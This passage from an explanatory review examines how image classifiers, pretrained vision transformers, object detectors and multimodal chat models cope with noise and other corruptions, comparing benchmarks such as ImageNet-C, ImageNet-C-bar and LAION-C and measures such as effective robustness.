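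The other method, from *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), looks for filters in the first stage of a network whose responses change little when noise and contrast changes alter the image. Early in training, it keeps the steadier half of these filters and replaces the rest with shuffled, flipped or transposed copies. It then freezes the whole set while the other layers continue to learn. It adds no noise to the images used for ordinary training.

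This lowered the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe from 80.7% to 79.5%. The next table gives the model's errors on several corruptions as a percentage of AlexNet's.

| Corruption | Standard training | Suppress and Diversify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 67.5 | 57.0 |
| Shot noise | 68.3 | 57.1 |
| Impulse noise | 68.7 | 57.4 |
| Snow | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| Fog | 48.8 | 52.5 |
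| Brightness | 46.4 | 50.2 |

The network did much better on noisy images but worse on clean images and on images with snow, fog or altered brightness. The loss on fog fits the trade-off between spatial frequencies that Yin and colleagues described, but training with noise doesn't always cause it. When Wiemann and colleagues trained a vision transformer with occasional Gaussian noise, its error fell by about five points on the three types of noise and by about three on fog.

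### How far do the gains spread?

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie argued in 2021 that the benefit of altering training images shrinks as the test corruptions become less like the alteration. A high score on ImageNet-C may then partly reflect a chance match between the training method and the benchmark. They built ImageNet-C-bar, which has ten further corruptions and can be used to check this, because a method that makes a network robust in general should help on both benchmarks.

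Yang and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar, using nine ResNet-50s that differed in augmentation and regularisation. On average, the mean corruption error fell by 4.0 points on ImageNet-C but didn't fall on ImageNet-C-bar. For the network trained with AugMix, it fell from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C and rose from 74.8 to 75.4 on ImageNet-C-bar.

Clean accuracy also fell by about 1.5 points on average, which probably hid some of the benefit on ImageNet-C-bar. A larger network, ConvNeXt-base, was an exception to the pattern and improved by about three points on both benchmarks.

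A small experiment makes the role of resemblance easier to see, because it changes the shape of the training noise directly. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, added noise to a network's internal features instead of its input images. They used a network with three convolutional layers and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes. The method has four steps:

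1. Train the network normally.
2. Corrupt the training images and record how the features after the second convolutional layer change.
3. Compute the covariance of those changes.
4. Freeze the layers up to that point and retrain the rest on clean images, adding Gaussian noise with that covariance to the features.

They compared this structured noise with unstructured noise, which has the same total variance but is independent across features and equally strong in each. The table gives accuracy at severity 4, with the structured noise matched to each test corruption.

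| Test corruption | No added noise | Unstructured noise | Structured noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 59% | 62% | 82% |
| Impulse noise | 57% | 69% | 82% |
| Motion blur | 30% | 29% | 64% |
| Contrast | 23% | 16% | 49% |
| Snow | 50% | 49% | 79% |

Unstructured noise helped somewhat on impulse noise and hardly at all on blur or snow. Structured noise helped a great deal on all five corruptions when its covariance came from the corruption being tested, but most of the benefit disappeared when the covariance came from a different one. The main exception was Gaussian and impulse noise, where a covariance from either worked well for the other. Brightness and snow also overlapped.

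This agrees with the idea that a network learns to ignore the particular directions in which its training noise moves the features. However, the method needs examples of the corruption in advance, and stronger noise reduced accuracy on clean images. Natural shifts rarely come with a clean and a shifted copy of the same photograph, so researchers usually can't compute their covariance this way.

### Noise and adversarial examples

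An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a classifier fail. The alteration can be far smaller than random noise that causes the same error. Ford and colleagues argued that this difference needs no special explanation, because if a classifier makes errors on images with random noise, some of the images it misclassifies must be very close to the clean image.

Suppose a flat boundary separates the images that a classifier gets right from those it gets wrong, so that the errors fill a half-space. Let d be the distance from a clean image to the boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and for Gaussian noise that part has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The image crosses the boundary when this part exceeds d, so the error rate is

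p = Φ(−d/σ), which gives d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With 1% error at σ = 0.1, the boundary is 0.23 away. The noise is much longer. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, its typical length is 0.1 · √3072, or 5.5. Almost all of the noise runs along the boundary and doesn't move the image closer to it, while an attacker can aim the whole alteration directly at the boundary.

The formula also shows why low error in noise doesn't remove adversarial examples. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, the distance to the nearest error only grows from 0.23 to 0.37. In practice, error rates don't get nearly that low for most images. Ford and colleagues measured the error rate around each CIFAR-10 test image separately and found that networks trained on noise still made many errors around most of them, so a few difficult images can't account for the remaining errors.

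We can roughly check the distances using the ResNet-50 measurements in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. Noise of length 39 makes the ordinary network misclassify half the images. An ImageNet input has about 150,000 values, so this length corresponds to a σ of 0.10. If all the correctly classified images were equally far from a flat boundary, that distance would be about 0.04.

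Actual attacks of length 0.12 lowered the network's accuracy from 75.2% to 41.1%, so the nearest error the attacks could find was typically a little over 0.12 away. The prediction is too small by a factor of about three, but it explains most of the more than 300-fold difference between 39 and 0.12. A single flat boundary could hardly match exactly, because real images have boundaries with many wrong classes, at varying distances.

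Assuming flat decision boundaries works less well for predicting the effect of training. Training on learned noise raised, from 39 to 137, the length of Gaussian noise at which half the images are misclassified. If the boundaries had simply moved 3.5 times further away, accuracy under the same attacks should have stayed above 60%, but it rose only to 50.1%. Noise training evidently removes errors in typical directions more thoroughly than it removes the nearest errors.

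Transfer in the reverse direction, from adversarial training to noise, is weaker still on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained against adversarial attacks had 58.1% accuracy under those attacks, but averaged about 17% on the three noises, compared with 27% for the ordinary network. Its clean accuracy was also much lower, at 60.5%. However, Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on noise on CIFAR-10.

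Results on the small clothing network give some support to the link. Preble and colleagues found that structured noise derived from Gaussian-noised images protected against several attacks about as well as structured noise derived from the attacks themselves. Under the strong version of one attack, accuracy was 33% with the Gaussian-derived noise and 25% with the attack-derived noise.

### Effective robustness

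Higher accuracy on new photographs doesn't show that a training method adds robustness, because more accurate models usually do better there anyway. Effective robustness, the height of a model above the linear trend, allows for this. Taori and colleagues defined it for a model f as

ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(clean accuracy of f),

where β is the shifted accuracy that the line for standard models predicts.

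Positive effective robustness doesn't guarantee a useful model. The artificial classifier that replaces half of a model's answers with random guesses has an effective robustness of five or six points on CIFAR-10.1, although it gets only 49% right. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted data when a method is applied to a given model. The half-random classifier's relative robustness is -39 points, because the original model gets 88% right. A useful method should score above zero on both measures.

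For corruptions such as Gaussian noise, where accuracy only loosely tracks clean accuracy, a model can lie well above the trend line without any special training, so its effective robustness partly reflects scatter around that line.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 with standard training, which set the baseline. Another 86 used a robustness method, such as adversarial training or special augmentation, and 30 had much more training data. For the models outside the standard group, they compared effective robustness on averaged corruptions with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

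The correlation between robustness to the corruptions and robustness on ImageNet-V2 was only 0.24, so the first accounted for about 6% of the variation in the second. For robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlation with robustness on ImageNet-V2 was −0.05. Several models were far above the trend line on corrupted images but almost exactly on it for ImageNet-V2.

Models showed little effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, and such a narrow range would tend to keep the correlation low. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the largest value was 2.1 points, for a network trained on 11,000 classes instead of 1,000. The next best models also gained from extra data. But the narrow range is itself a finding, because methods that gained many points on corrupted images gained almost nothing on new photographs.

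Results on video were different. Taori and colleagues compared a model's accuracy on one frame with its accuracy on the worst of the neighbouring frames, which look almost the same to people. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were less accurate on the worst frames than ordinary ones, by 8.5 points on the first dataset and 0.7 on the second, because they started from a lower accuracy, even though they lost less between frames.

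Taori and colleagues point out that the weak correlation for corruptions concerns an average over many kinds, so a particular corruption could still be a good predictor. When they looked at corruptions one by one, none predicted robustness consistently across the natural shifts, but brightness and Gaussian blur did better than most on new photographs. However, training on brightness changes or Gaussian blur didn't give models substantial effective robustness on those photographs.

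### Can a better choice of corruptions predict natural shifts?

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, thought the choice of corruptions might be the problem, since ImageNet-C could give too much weight to a few kinds. They started with 40 corruptions and trained a ResNet-18 on each. They described two corruptions as overlapping if training on either made the network robust to the other.

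Grouping the corruptions by overlap gave six categories. Five correspond roughly to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour, and the sixth is a mixture. The categories also fit other models well. Across 21 networks, the accuracy losses on two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when both belonged to the same category and 0.10 when they belonged to different ones. This is further evidence that robustness to one kind of damage only weakly predicts robustness to another.

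They then drew many sets of 18 corruptions at random, three from each category, and compared them with ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. ImageNet-P is an older benchmark that measures how often predictions change along a sequence of slightly altered images. The table shows how strongly the networks' robustness on each kind of benchmark correlates with their robustness on five natural shifts.

| Natural shift | ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P | Balanced sets, average |
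| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-A (photographs a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and so on) | 0.44 to 0.57 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.51 to 0.64 | 0.73 |
| ObjectNet (unusual angles and backgrounds) | 0.81 to 0.82 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.79 |

Balanced sets predicted three of the shifts better, made little difference on ObjectNet and did worse on ImageNet-V2. Covering more categories helped even when the number of corruptions stayed the same. With six corruptions, the average correlation was 0.67 when they came from two categories and 0.72 when they came from six.

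Laugros and colleagues defined robustness as the raw loss of accuracy, without subtracting what clean accuracy predicts, so their correlations aren't directly comparable to the much lower 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found. Raw losses can be strongly correlated even when no model has any effective robustness.

For example, suppose four models with clean accuracies of 70%, 90%, 95% and 99% lie exactly on the CIFAR-10 lines for CIFAR-10.1 and fog. They would lose about 11, 9, 7 and 3 points on CIFAR-10.1, and about 12, 10, 8 and 3 points on fog. The correlation between the two sets of losses is almost 1, even though every model has zero effective robustness on both shifts.

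Laugros and colleagues reported checking that the models had comparable clean accuracies. But their models range from ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt-101 with extra training data, so clean accuracy probably accounts for part of the correlation. That would also explain why the correlation is so high for ImageNet-V2, where accuracy follows clean accuracy almost perfectly. The comparison between corruption sets is more informative than the absolute values, since every set used the same models. It suggests that a varied set of corruptions is a better test for drawings and difficult photographs, but it doesn't change the weak result for effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

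### Drawings and sculptures

Among natural shifts, robustness training has most clearly helped on ImageNet-R. It counts as a natural shift because its images are new, but it changes their style and often removes the usual textures. Taori and colleagues found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for a network trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, another method based on synthetic image changes. An adversarially trained network reached 22.7 points, and its accuracy on ImageNet-R was 5.7 points higher than without that training.

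Occasional noise during training gives smaller gains. In tests by Wiemann and colleagues, a ResNet-50 did best when trained with impulse noise, and a vision transformer did best with Gaussian noise. Both networks had far higher errors on ImageNet-C than other papers report for similar networks, so the differences between error rates in this table are more informative than the error rates themselves.

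| Network and noise | Clean error | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, none | 25.8% | 89.1% | 63.2% |
| ResNet-50, impulse | 25.1% | 87.3% | 61.8% |
| Vision transformer, none | 20.1% | 69.5% | 55.9% |
| Vision transformer, Gaussian | 19.5% | 66.1% | 53.8% |

Clean error also fell, and a better classifier should do better on ImageNet-R anyway. On the probit scale, the gain on ImageNet-R was about 1.7 times the clean gain for the ResNet-50 and 2.5 times for the transformer. Training with noise therefore added effective robustness only if the line for standard models has a slope below these ratios. Both ratios are uncertain because the clean gain is only about three times the statistical error for the ResNet-50 and less than twice the error for the transformer.

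Wiemann and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other training methods, giving ten pairs of networks for each architecture, with one network in each pair trained with noise and the other without. The more the noise reduced error on ImageNet-C, the more it tended to reduce error on ImageNet-R, with a correlation of 0.78 for the ResNet-50s and 0.89 for the transformers. The true link may be weaker, because clean error often moved in the same direction and several pairs share a baseline. Still, the contrast with ImageNet-V2 is plausible, because noise hides fine texture, which drawings often lack, whereas the new photographs in ImageNet-V2 have the same kinds of texture as the original ImageNet photographs.

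### Real bad weather

Yang and colleagues tested their filter-selection method on street scenes, where models label every pixel as road, car, person and so on. The score is the average overlap between predicted and correct regions, in percent. The table shows how much the method changed six models' scores on synthetic corruptions and on photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness.

| Model | Change on synthetic corruptions | Change in real conditions |
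| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepLabV3+ | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| PSPNet | +3.5 | +1.6 |
| Mask2Former | +6.3 | −0.2 |
| CCNet | +4.0 | −0.3 |
| DANet | +4.0 | +0.1 |
| GCNet | +3.5 | +3.8 |

The average gain was about 4 points on synthetic corruptions and less than 1 point in real conditions. Mask2Former gained most on the corruptions and nothing in real conditions, while nearly all of the real-world gain came from GCNet and PSPNet. Scores on clean street scenes fell by 0.3 to 2.0 points, and this drop may have hidden a small benefit from the method.

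The results also depended on the conditions. In real fog, five of the six models improved and the sixth stayed the same. At night, in rain and in snow, some models gained more than two points and others lost more than two. CCNet gained 5.2 points at night and lost 5.4 in rain.

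## Do large pretrained models still differ on noise at equal clean accuracy?

Most networks in the scatter plots so far were trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet alone. Many current models are first trained on a much larger collection, often billions of web images, and then on ImageNet. These models still differ on noise. Two pretrained vision transformers with clean accuracies of 86.6% and 86.7% score 66.6% and 77.5%, respectively, under the same Gaussian noise.

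Mostly indirect evidence supports a rise in average accuracy on noise, but the average can rise without narrowing the gaps between models with equal clean accuracy. The evidence doesn't show that these gaps have closed. They could also shrink without producing a tight linear trend, and the trend for Gaussian noise is still loose among the models with published figures.

### Scores on ImageNet-C have risen

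*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) lists 40 models that score at least 60% on ImageNet-C, where an ordinary ResNet-50 averages 39%. Three of ImageNet-C's 15 main corruptions are types of noise, so accuracy on noise has probably risen too, but the average doesn't show by how much.

Li and colleagues doubt that the higher scores reflect better generalisation. LAION, a family of datasets of captioned web images, already includes blurred, compressed and grainy pictures. A model trained on LAION may do well on ImageNet-C because its training data contained the same kinds of corruption.

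They therefore designed six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web:

- mosaic: small pictures of matching colour replace the tiles of the image
- glitched: strips of the image move sideways and the colour channels separate
- vertical lines: short bent line segments redraw the image
- geometric shapes: overlapping circles, squares and stars cover it
- stickers: patches of other photographs cover it
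- luminance checkerboard: neighbouring squares become lighter or darker

Each distortion has five strengths, and the task is to sort images into 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, two multimodal chat models (both long superseded) and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The table gives some of the results, with clean accuracy measured on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes.

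| Model or observer | Clean accuracy | LAION-C average | Geometric shapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EVA-G | 89.8% | 67.5% | 81.0% |
| ViT-L, CLIP | 88.3% | 57.8% | 55.4% |
| BEiT-v2-B | 85.6% | 42.2% | 11.4% |
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 85.5% | 47.1% | 42.4% |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 85.4% | 36.4% | 37.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 19.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4o | – | 54.1% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 50.2% | 60.9% |
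| Best person | – | 55.2% | 40.4% |
| Average person | – | 47.0% | 34.3% |

The distorted images still contain enough information to classify most of them. Training one large transformer on these distortions raised its accuracy from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 25% to 67% on stickers.

On LAION-C too, clean accuracy predicts the average across distortions fairly well but can predict accuracy on a single distortion much less well. Across the 16 classifiers with published scores, R² on the probit scale is 0.93 for the average but only 0.56 for geometric shapes, largely because the two BEiT-v2 models do so badly on them. BEiT-v2 learns by predicting hidden parts of images, and its base version scores 31 points below a transformer trained on labelled data that has the same clean accuracy.

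### Do web images already contain pixel noise?

The argument about web data covers noise, but the evidence for noise is limited. Li and colleagues write that noise and blur no longer count as a distribution shift, and show LAION pictures resembling each of the four ImageNet-C families. They found these pictures by searching for the names of the corruptions and related concepts. They didn't count how many LAION images are noisy, and their abstract mentions only blur and JPEG artefacts as examples.

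They also measured the distance between LAION and each benchmark with the FID, which compares the mean and covariance of image features. The distance was about 40 for ImageNet-C and 70 for LAION-C. This suggests that ImageNet-C is closer to web images overall, but the measurement doesn't separate noise from the other corruptions.

Training on grainy web photographs may also prepare a model poorly for white noise, because websites usually shrink and compress photographs, and both steps change fine grain. In tests by Ford and colleagues, light JPEG compression undid most of the benefit of noise training, so a network that copes with one kind of grain can fail on another. How far this applies to web-trained models is conjecture.

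Noise remains difficult for CLIP. Of the 19 corruptions that *SwordBench* examined, only Gaussian and shot noise lowered accuracy consistently across CLIP models with different image encoders.

### Gaussian noise on 1,174 pretrained models

Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of noise on pretrained models in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*. They tested all 1,174 pretrained models in timm, a public library, on ImageNet images with and without Gaussian noise. The noise's standard deviation varied between 0.10 and 0.22, which falls between severities 1 and 4 of ImageNet-C.

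The published ranks and accuracies imply that the median model gets about 82% on clean images and 58% on noisy ones. The middle half of the models runs from about 79% to 84% on clean images, but from roughly 45% to 68% on noisy ones. Noise also changes the order of the models. One transformer drops from 302nd place to 657th, and another climbs from 1,075th to 569th. A steep line relating clean to noisy accuracy could produce the wider range without any scatter, but it would not change the order.

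These pairs have nearly equal clean accuracy:

| Vision transformer | Clean | Gaussian noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny, 384-pixel input | 78.4% | 30.5% |
| Base, 384-pixel input, larger patches | 78.8% | 59.7% |
| Base, 384-pixel input, original training recipe | 84.2% | 54.9% |
| Medium, 256-pixel input | 84.5% | 73.1% |
| Base, 224-pixel input, CLIP | 85.3% | 67.1% |
| Base, 224-pixel input, labelled images | 85.1% | 74.5% |
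| Base, 384-pixel input, CLIP | 86.6% | 66.6% |
| 150 million parameters, 256-pixel input | 86.7% | 77.5% |

The paper reports clean and noisy accuracy for 42 vision transformers, 13 of them CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. On the probit scale, noisy accuracy rises steeply with clean accuracy (slope 1.44), but the fit is loose (R² = 0.62). Predictions from the fitted line are typically off by 0.16 probit units, or about six percentage points. R² is about 0.65 among the CLIP models and among the others, so mixing the two groups isn't the main source of scatter.

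Ten of the 42 models have clean accuracies between 85% and 86%, and their noisy accuracies range from 65.6% to 76.6%. That 11-point spread is smaller than the 40 points among CIFAR-10 networks with 92% to 95% clean accuracy, but the noise, images and models all differ, so we can't conclude that pretraining has narrowed the spread.

The R² of 0.62 is not necessarily an improvement on the 0.44 for CIFAR-10 either, for the same reasons. Vision transformers also use layer normalisation, which was associated with a somewhat tighter trend even among small networks. Kim, Kawano and colleagues chose these 42 models to illustrate the effects of design, so the full collection could have a higher or lower R². They tested only Gaussian noise and analysed shot and impulse noise only in theory.

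### Higher resolution, lower noisy accuracy

Some design choices, such as using larger input images, can raise clean accuracy while lowering noisy accuracy. The 42 models include 17 pairs of versions that differ mainly in input image size. The version with larger inputs has higher clean accuracy in all 17 pairs and lower noisy accuracy in 12. On average, its accuracy is 2.0 points higher on clean images and 1.4 points lower on noisy ones.

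One possible explanation is that shrinking an image averages out some of its noise. Going from 384 to 224 pixels across, with proper smoothing, leaves about (224/384)², or 34%, of the noise variance per pixel. A network with smaller inputs therefore receives less noise, as long as the noise is present before the image is shrunk.

Kim, Kawano and colleagues explain the effect of patch size in a similar way. A transformer's first layer applies filters to square patches of k by k pixels. If a filter averages over its patch, the noise variance in its output falls as 1/k², so doubling the patch width cuts the variance to a quarter.

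The evidence for patch size is weaker because robustness was measured by the change in a model's rank from clean to noisy images. A model near the bottom on clean images has more room to rise than to fall. One transformer ranked 862nd on clean images with 16-pixel patches and 1,075th with 32-pixel patches. The 32-pixel version rose more places under noise, but its noisy accuracy was still lower, at 58.4% against 62.2%.

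An experiment on pooling isolates one design choice more clearly. An early layer of a ResNet normally keeps the largest value in each small window of features (max pooling). The researchers trained ResNets that averaged the values instead. On photographs of aircraft, this raised a ResNet-50 variant's clean accuracy from 68.8% to 69.6% and its noisy accuracy from 31.5% to 44.8%. Across five datasets, noisy accuracy rose by between half a point and 13 points, while clean accuracy moved by less than two points in either direction.

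Averaging k values with independent noise of variance σ² reduces the error variance to σ²/k, while taking the maximum tends to pick whichever value the noise has pushed up most. For nine equal values, the mean squared error is 0.11σ² for the average and 2.56σ² for the maximum. This calculation also supports the earlier conjecture that differences in pooling contribute to the scatter in accuracy on noisy images.

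### Does pretraining itself matter?

If training on web images had prepared CLIP models for noise, they should do better on noisy images than equally accurate models trained on smaller labelled collections. But among the table's base-size transformers with 224-pixel inputs, the CLIP model does 7.4 points worse on noise. CLIP also does worse in the pair with about 86.6% clean accuracy, though those two models differ in more than their training data. Fine-tuning on clean ImageNet pictures may have removed some of CLIP's earlier robustness.

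Kim, Kawano and colleagues attribute most of CLIP's weakness to a small detail of preprocessing. Before a picture enters a network, the program subtracts a mean from each colour and divides by a standard deviation. CLIP divides by about 0.27, while many other vision transformers divide by 0.5, so the same noise enters CLIP almost twice as large. If L limits how strongly the network can amplify a change in its input, then

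change in output ≤ (L / smallest divisor) × size of the noise,

and this limit is 1.91 times higher for CLIP. But the smaller divisor magnifies the picture as much as the noise. The ratio of signal to noise stays the same, so the limit alone doesn't explain the lower accuracy.

They also tested the idea directly by fine-tuning the same transformer design from different pretrained weights on photographs of cats and dogs:

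| Pretraining | Noisy accuracy, CLIP's divisors | Noisy accuracy, divisor 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, OpenAI's data | 70.2% | 77.3% |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 54.0% | 75.6% |
| Masked autoencoder | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Labelled images, ImageNet-21k | 91.9% | 92.6% |

The masked autoencoder is a self-supervised model trained to fill in hidden patches. Changing the divisor helps CLIP a great deal, but both CLIP models still trail the model pretrained on ImageNet-21k (about 14 million labelled pictures) by about 15 points on noisy images. Their clean accuracies differ by less than three points. Preprocessing therefore explains part of the gap, and the rest must come from differences in pretraining.

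The full experiment has nine sets of pretrained weights and five datasets. With the divisor fixed at 0.5, R² between clean and noisy accuracy is about 0.72 on aircraft and between 0.8 and 0.9 on the other four. All five values are higher than the 0.62 across mixed designs, as one would expect if design causes some of the scatter. But each fit uses only nine points, and models with similar clean accuracy can still differ on noisy images. On pets, two models with 93.9% and 94.4% clean accuracy get 78.5% and 89.2% with noise.

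### Object detectors

Open-vocabulary object detectors locate objects that a user names in words. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) tested six families of these detectors on altered images. It measured relative robustness, the score on altered images divided by the score on clean ones, and reported a roughly linear relationship between this ratio and clean accuracy. The outliers were mostly fine-tuned models.

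This relationship differs from the linear trend because the ratio already includes clean accuracy. Models that lie exactly on an ordinary linear trend can also produce it, because the more accurate ones usually lose less accuracy on noisy images.

The relationship is also weak in the published detection scores, which are measured as average precision. For pixelated images, R² between the clean score and relative robustness is only 0.28 across the 31 detectors not labelled as fine-tuned. A YOLO-World detector and a GLIP detector both score 46.7 on clean images, but on pixelated images the YOLO-World detector scores 9.6 and the GLIP detector 25.7. Under motion blur they score nearly the same, at 29.5 and 29.9.

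Pathak and colleagues show the linear relationship only for pixelation. They also give full results for motion blur and air turbulence, but none of these three corruptions is pixel noise. They tested salt-and-pepper noise and simulated camera noise as well, but report those results only grouped by type of image encoder. Detectors with similar encoders had similar robustness, while the size of the pretraining dataset mattered little. Under pixelation, dataset size had a correlation with robustness of 0.35 on one benchmark and 0.23 on another, compared with 0.68 and 0.66 for model size.

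### Multimodal chat models

Multimodal chat models answer questions about pictures, so their errors can come from language and reasoning as well as vision. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of these models on 849 multiple-choice questions, with 19 corruptions at five severities. The most accurate model, Qwen2.5-VL, fell from 66.7% on clean images to an average of 55.2% on corrupted ones. The least accurate, Emu3-Chat, fell only from 35.2% to 31.1%, but it was already close to random guessing and had little accuracy to lose.

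Across the 13 models, clean accuracy predicts accuracy averaged over all these corruptions very well (R² = 0.98 on the probit scale). It may predict accuracy on noise much less well. Sui and colleagues don't report noise separately for each model, so their results can't rule this out.

Blur did more damage than any other corruption to answers that were correct on clean images, as measured by a score that combines correctness with the model's confidence. The choice of questions may favour this result. The team kept questions on which corruption changed the answers of three small models, which left a larger share of maps, charts and web pages, where fine detail matters.

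Average accuracy also hides changes in opposite directions. Corruption turned 23% of correct answers into wrong ones and 10% of wrong answers into correct ones.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy and robustness under 14 corruptions were only weakly correlated in MMRobust-Bench. This is compatible with the tight trend if robustness there means the share of its accuracy that a model keeps under corruption. That share can be nearly independent of clean accuracy even when corrupted accuracy follows clean accuracy closely.

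Separate results for each corruption would be more informative. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests 42 corruptions at three severities and reports each model's largest drop in accuracy. A similar test that reported clean and noisy accuracy for many chat models would show whether the two are only weakly related in these models.

### What counts as a shift when the training data are unknown?

Noisy images are a distribution shift only for a model that hasn't trained on similar images. For a network trained only on ImageNet, anyone can check that the training images rarely contain strong noise. But the developers of many large models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check it, and they may not know whether the developers added noise during training.

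Even when a dataset is public, it only partly settles whether a model was trained on noise. If 0.1% of two billion web images are noisy, the dataset contains two million noisy images, more than the ImageNet training set's total of about 1.3 million. Yet noise is still rare in that dataset, and the noisy images may not resemble the benchmark's. It is more useful to ask how many training images resemble the benchmark's noisy images, and how closely, than whether the training data contains any noise.

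Clean accuracy also becomes harder to define. For a CLIP model that has never trained on ImageNet, even the ordinary ImageNet test images come from a different distribution than its training data. Fine-tuning on ImageNet largely removes this problem, so the results for the 42 transformers are easier to interpret than those for chat models.

The difficulty of a benchmark is a poor guide to whether a model saw similar images in training. Li and colleagues treat low scores on LAION-C as one sign that its images are unfamiliar, but they acknowledge that a high score could mean either good generalisation or familiar images. The FID has a related weakness, because it compares features from a CLIP model, which may miss differences in fine grain.

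A scatter plot of accuracy on original and noisy copies of the same images avoids part of this difficulty, because it can show whether clean accuracy is enough to choose a model for noisy conditions, whatever the models were trained on. To test whether a model can handle new distortions, researchers need ones that weren't in its training data, but published distortions can end up in later training data. Li and colleagues therefore ask developers not to train on LAION-C.
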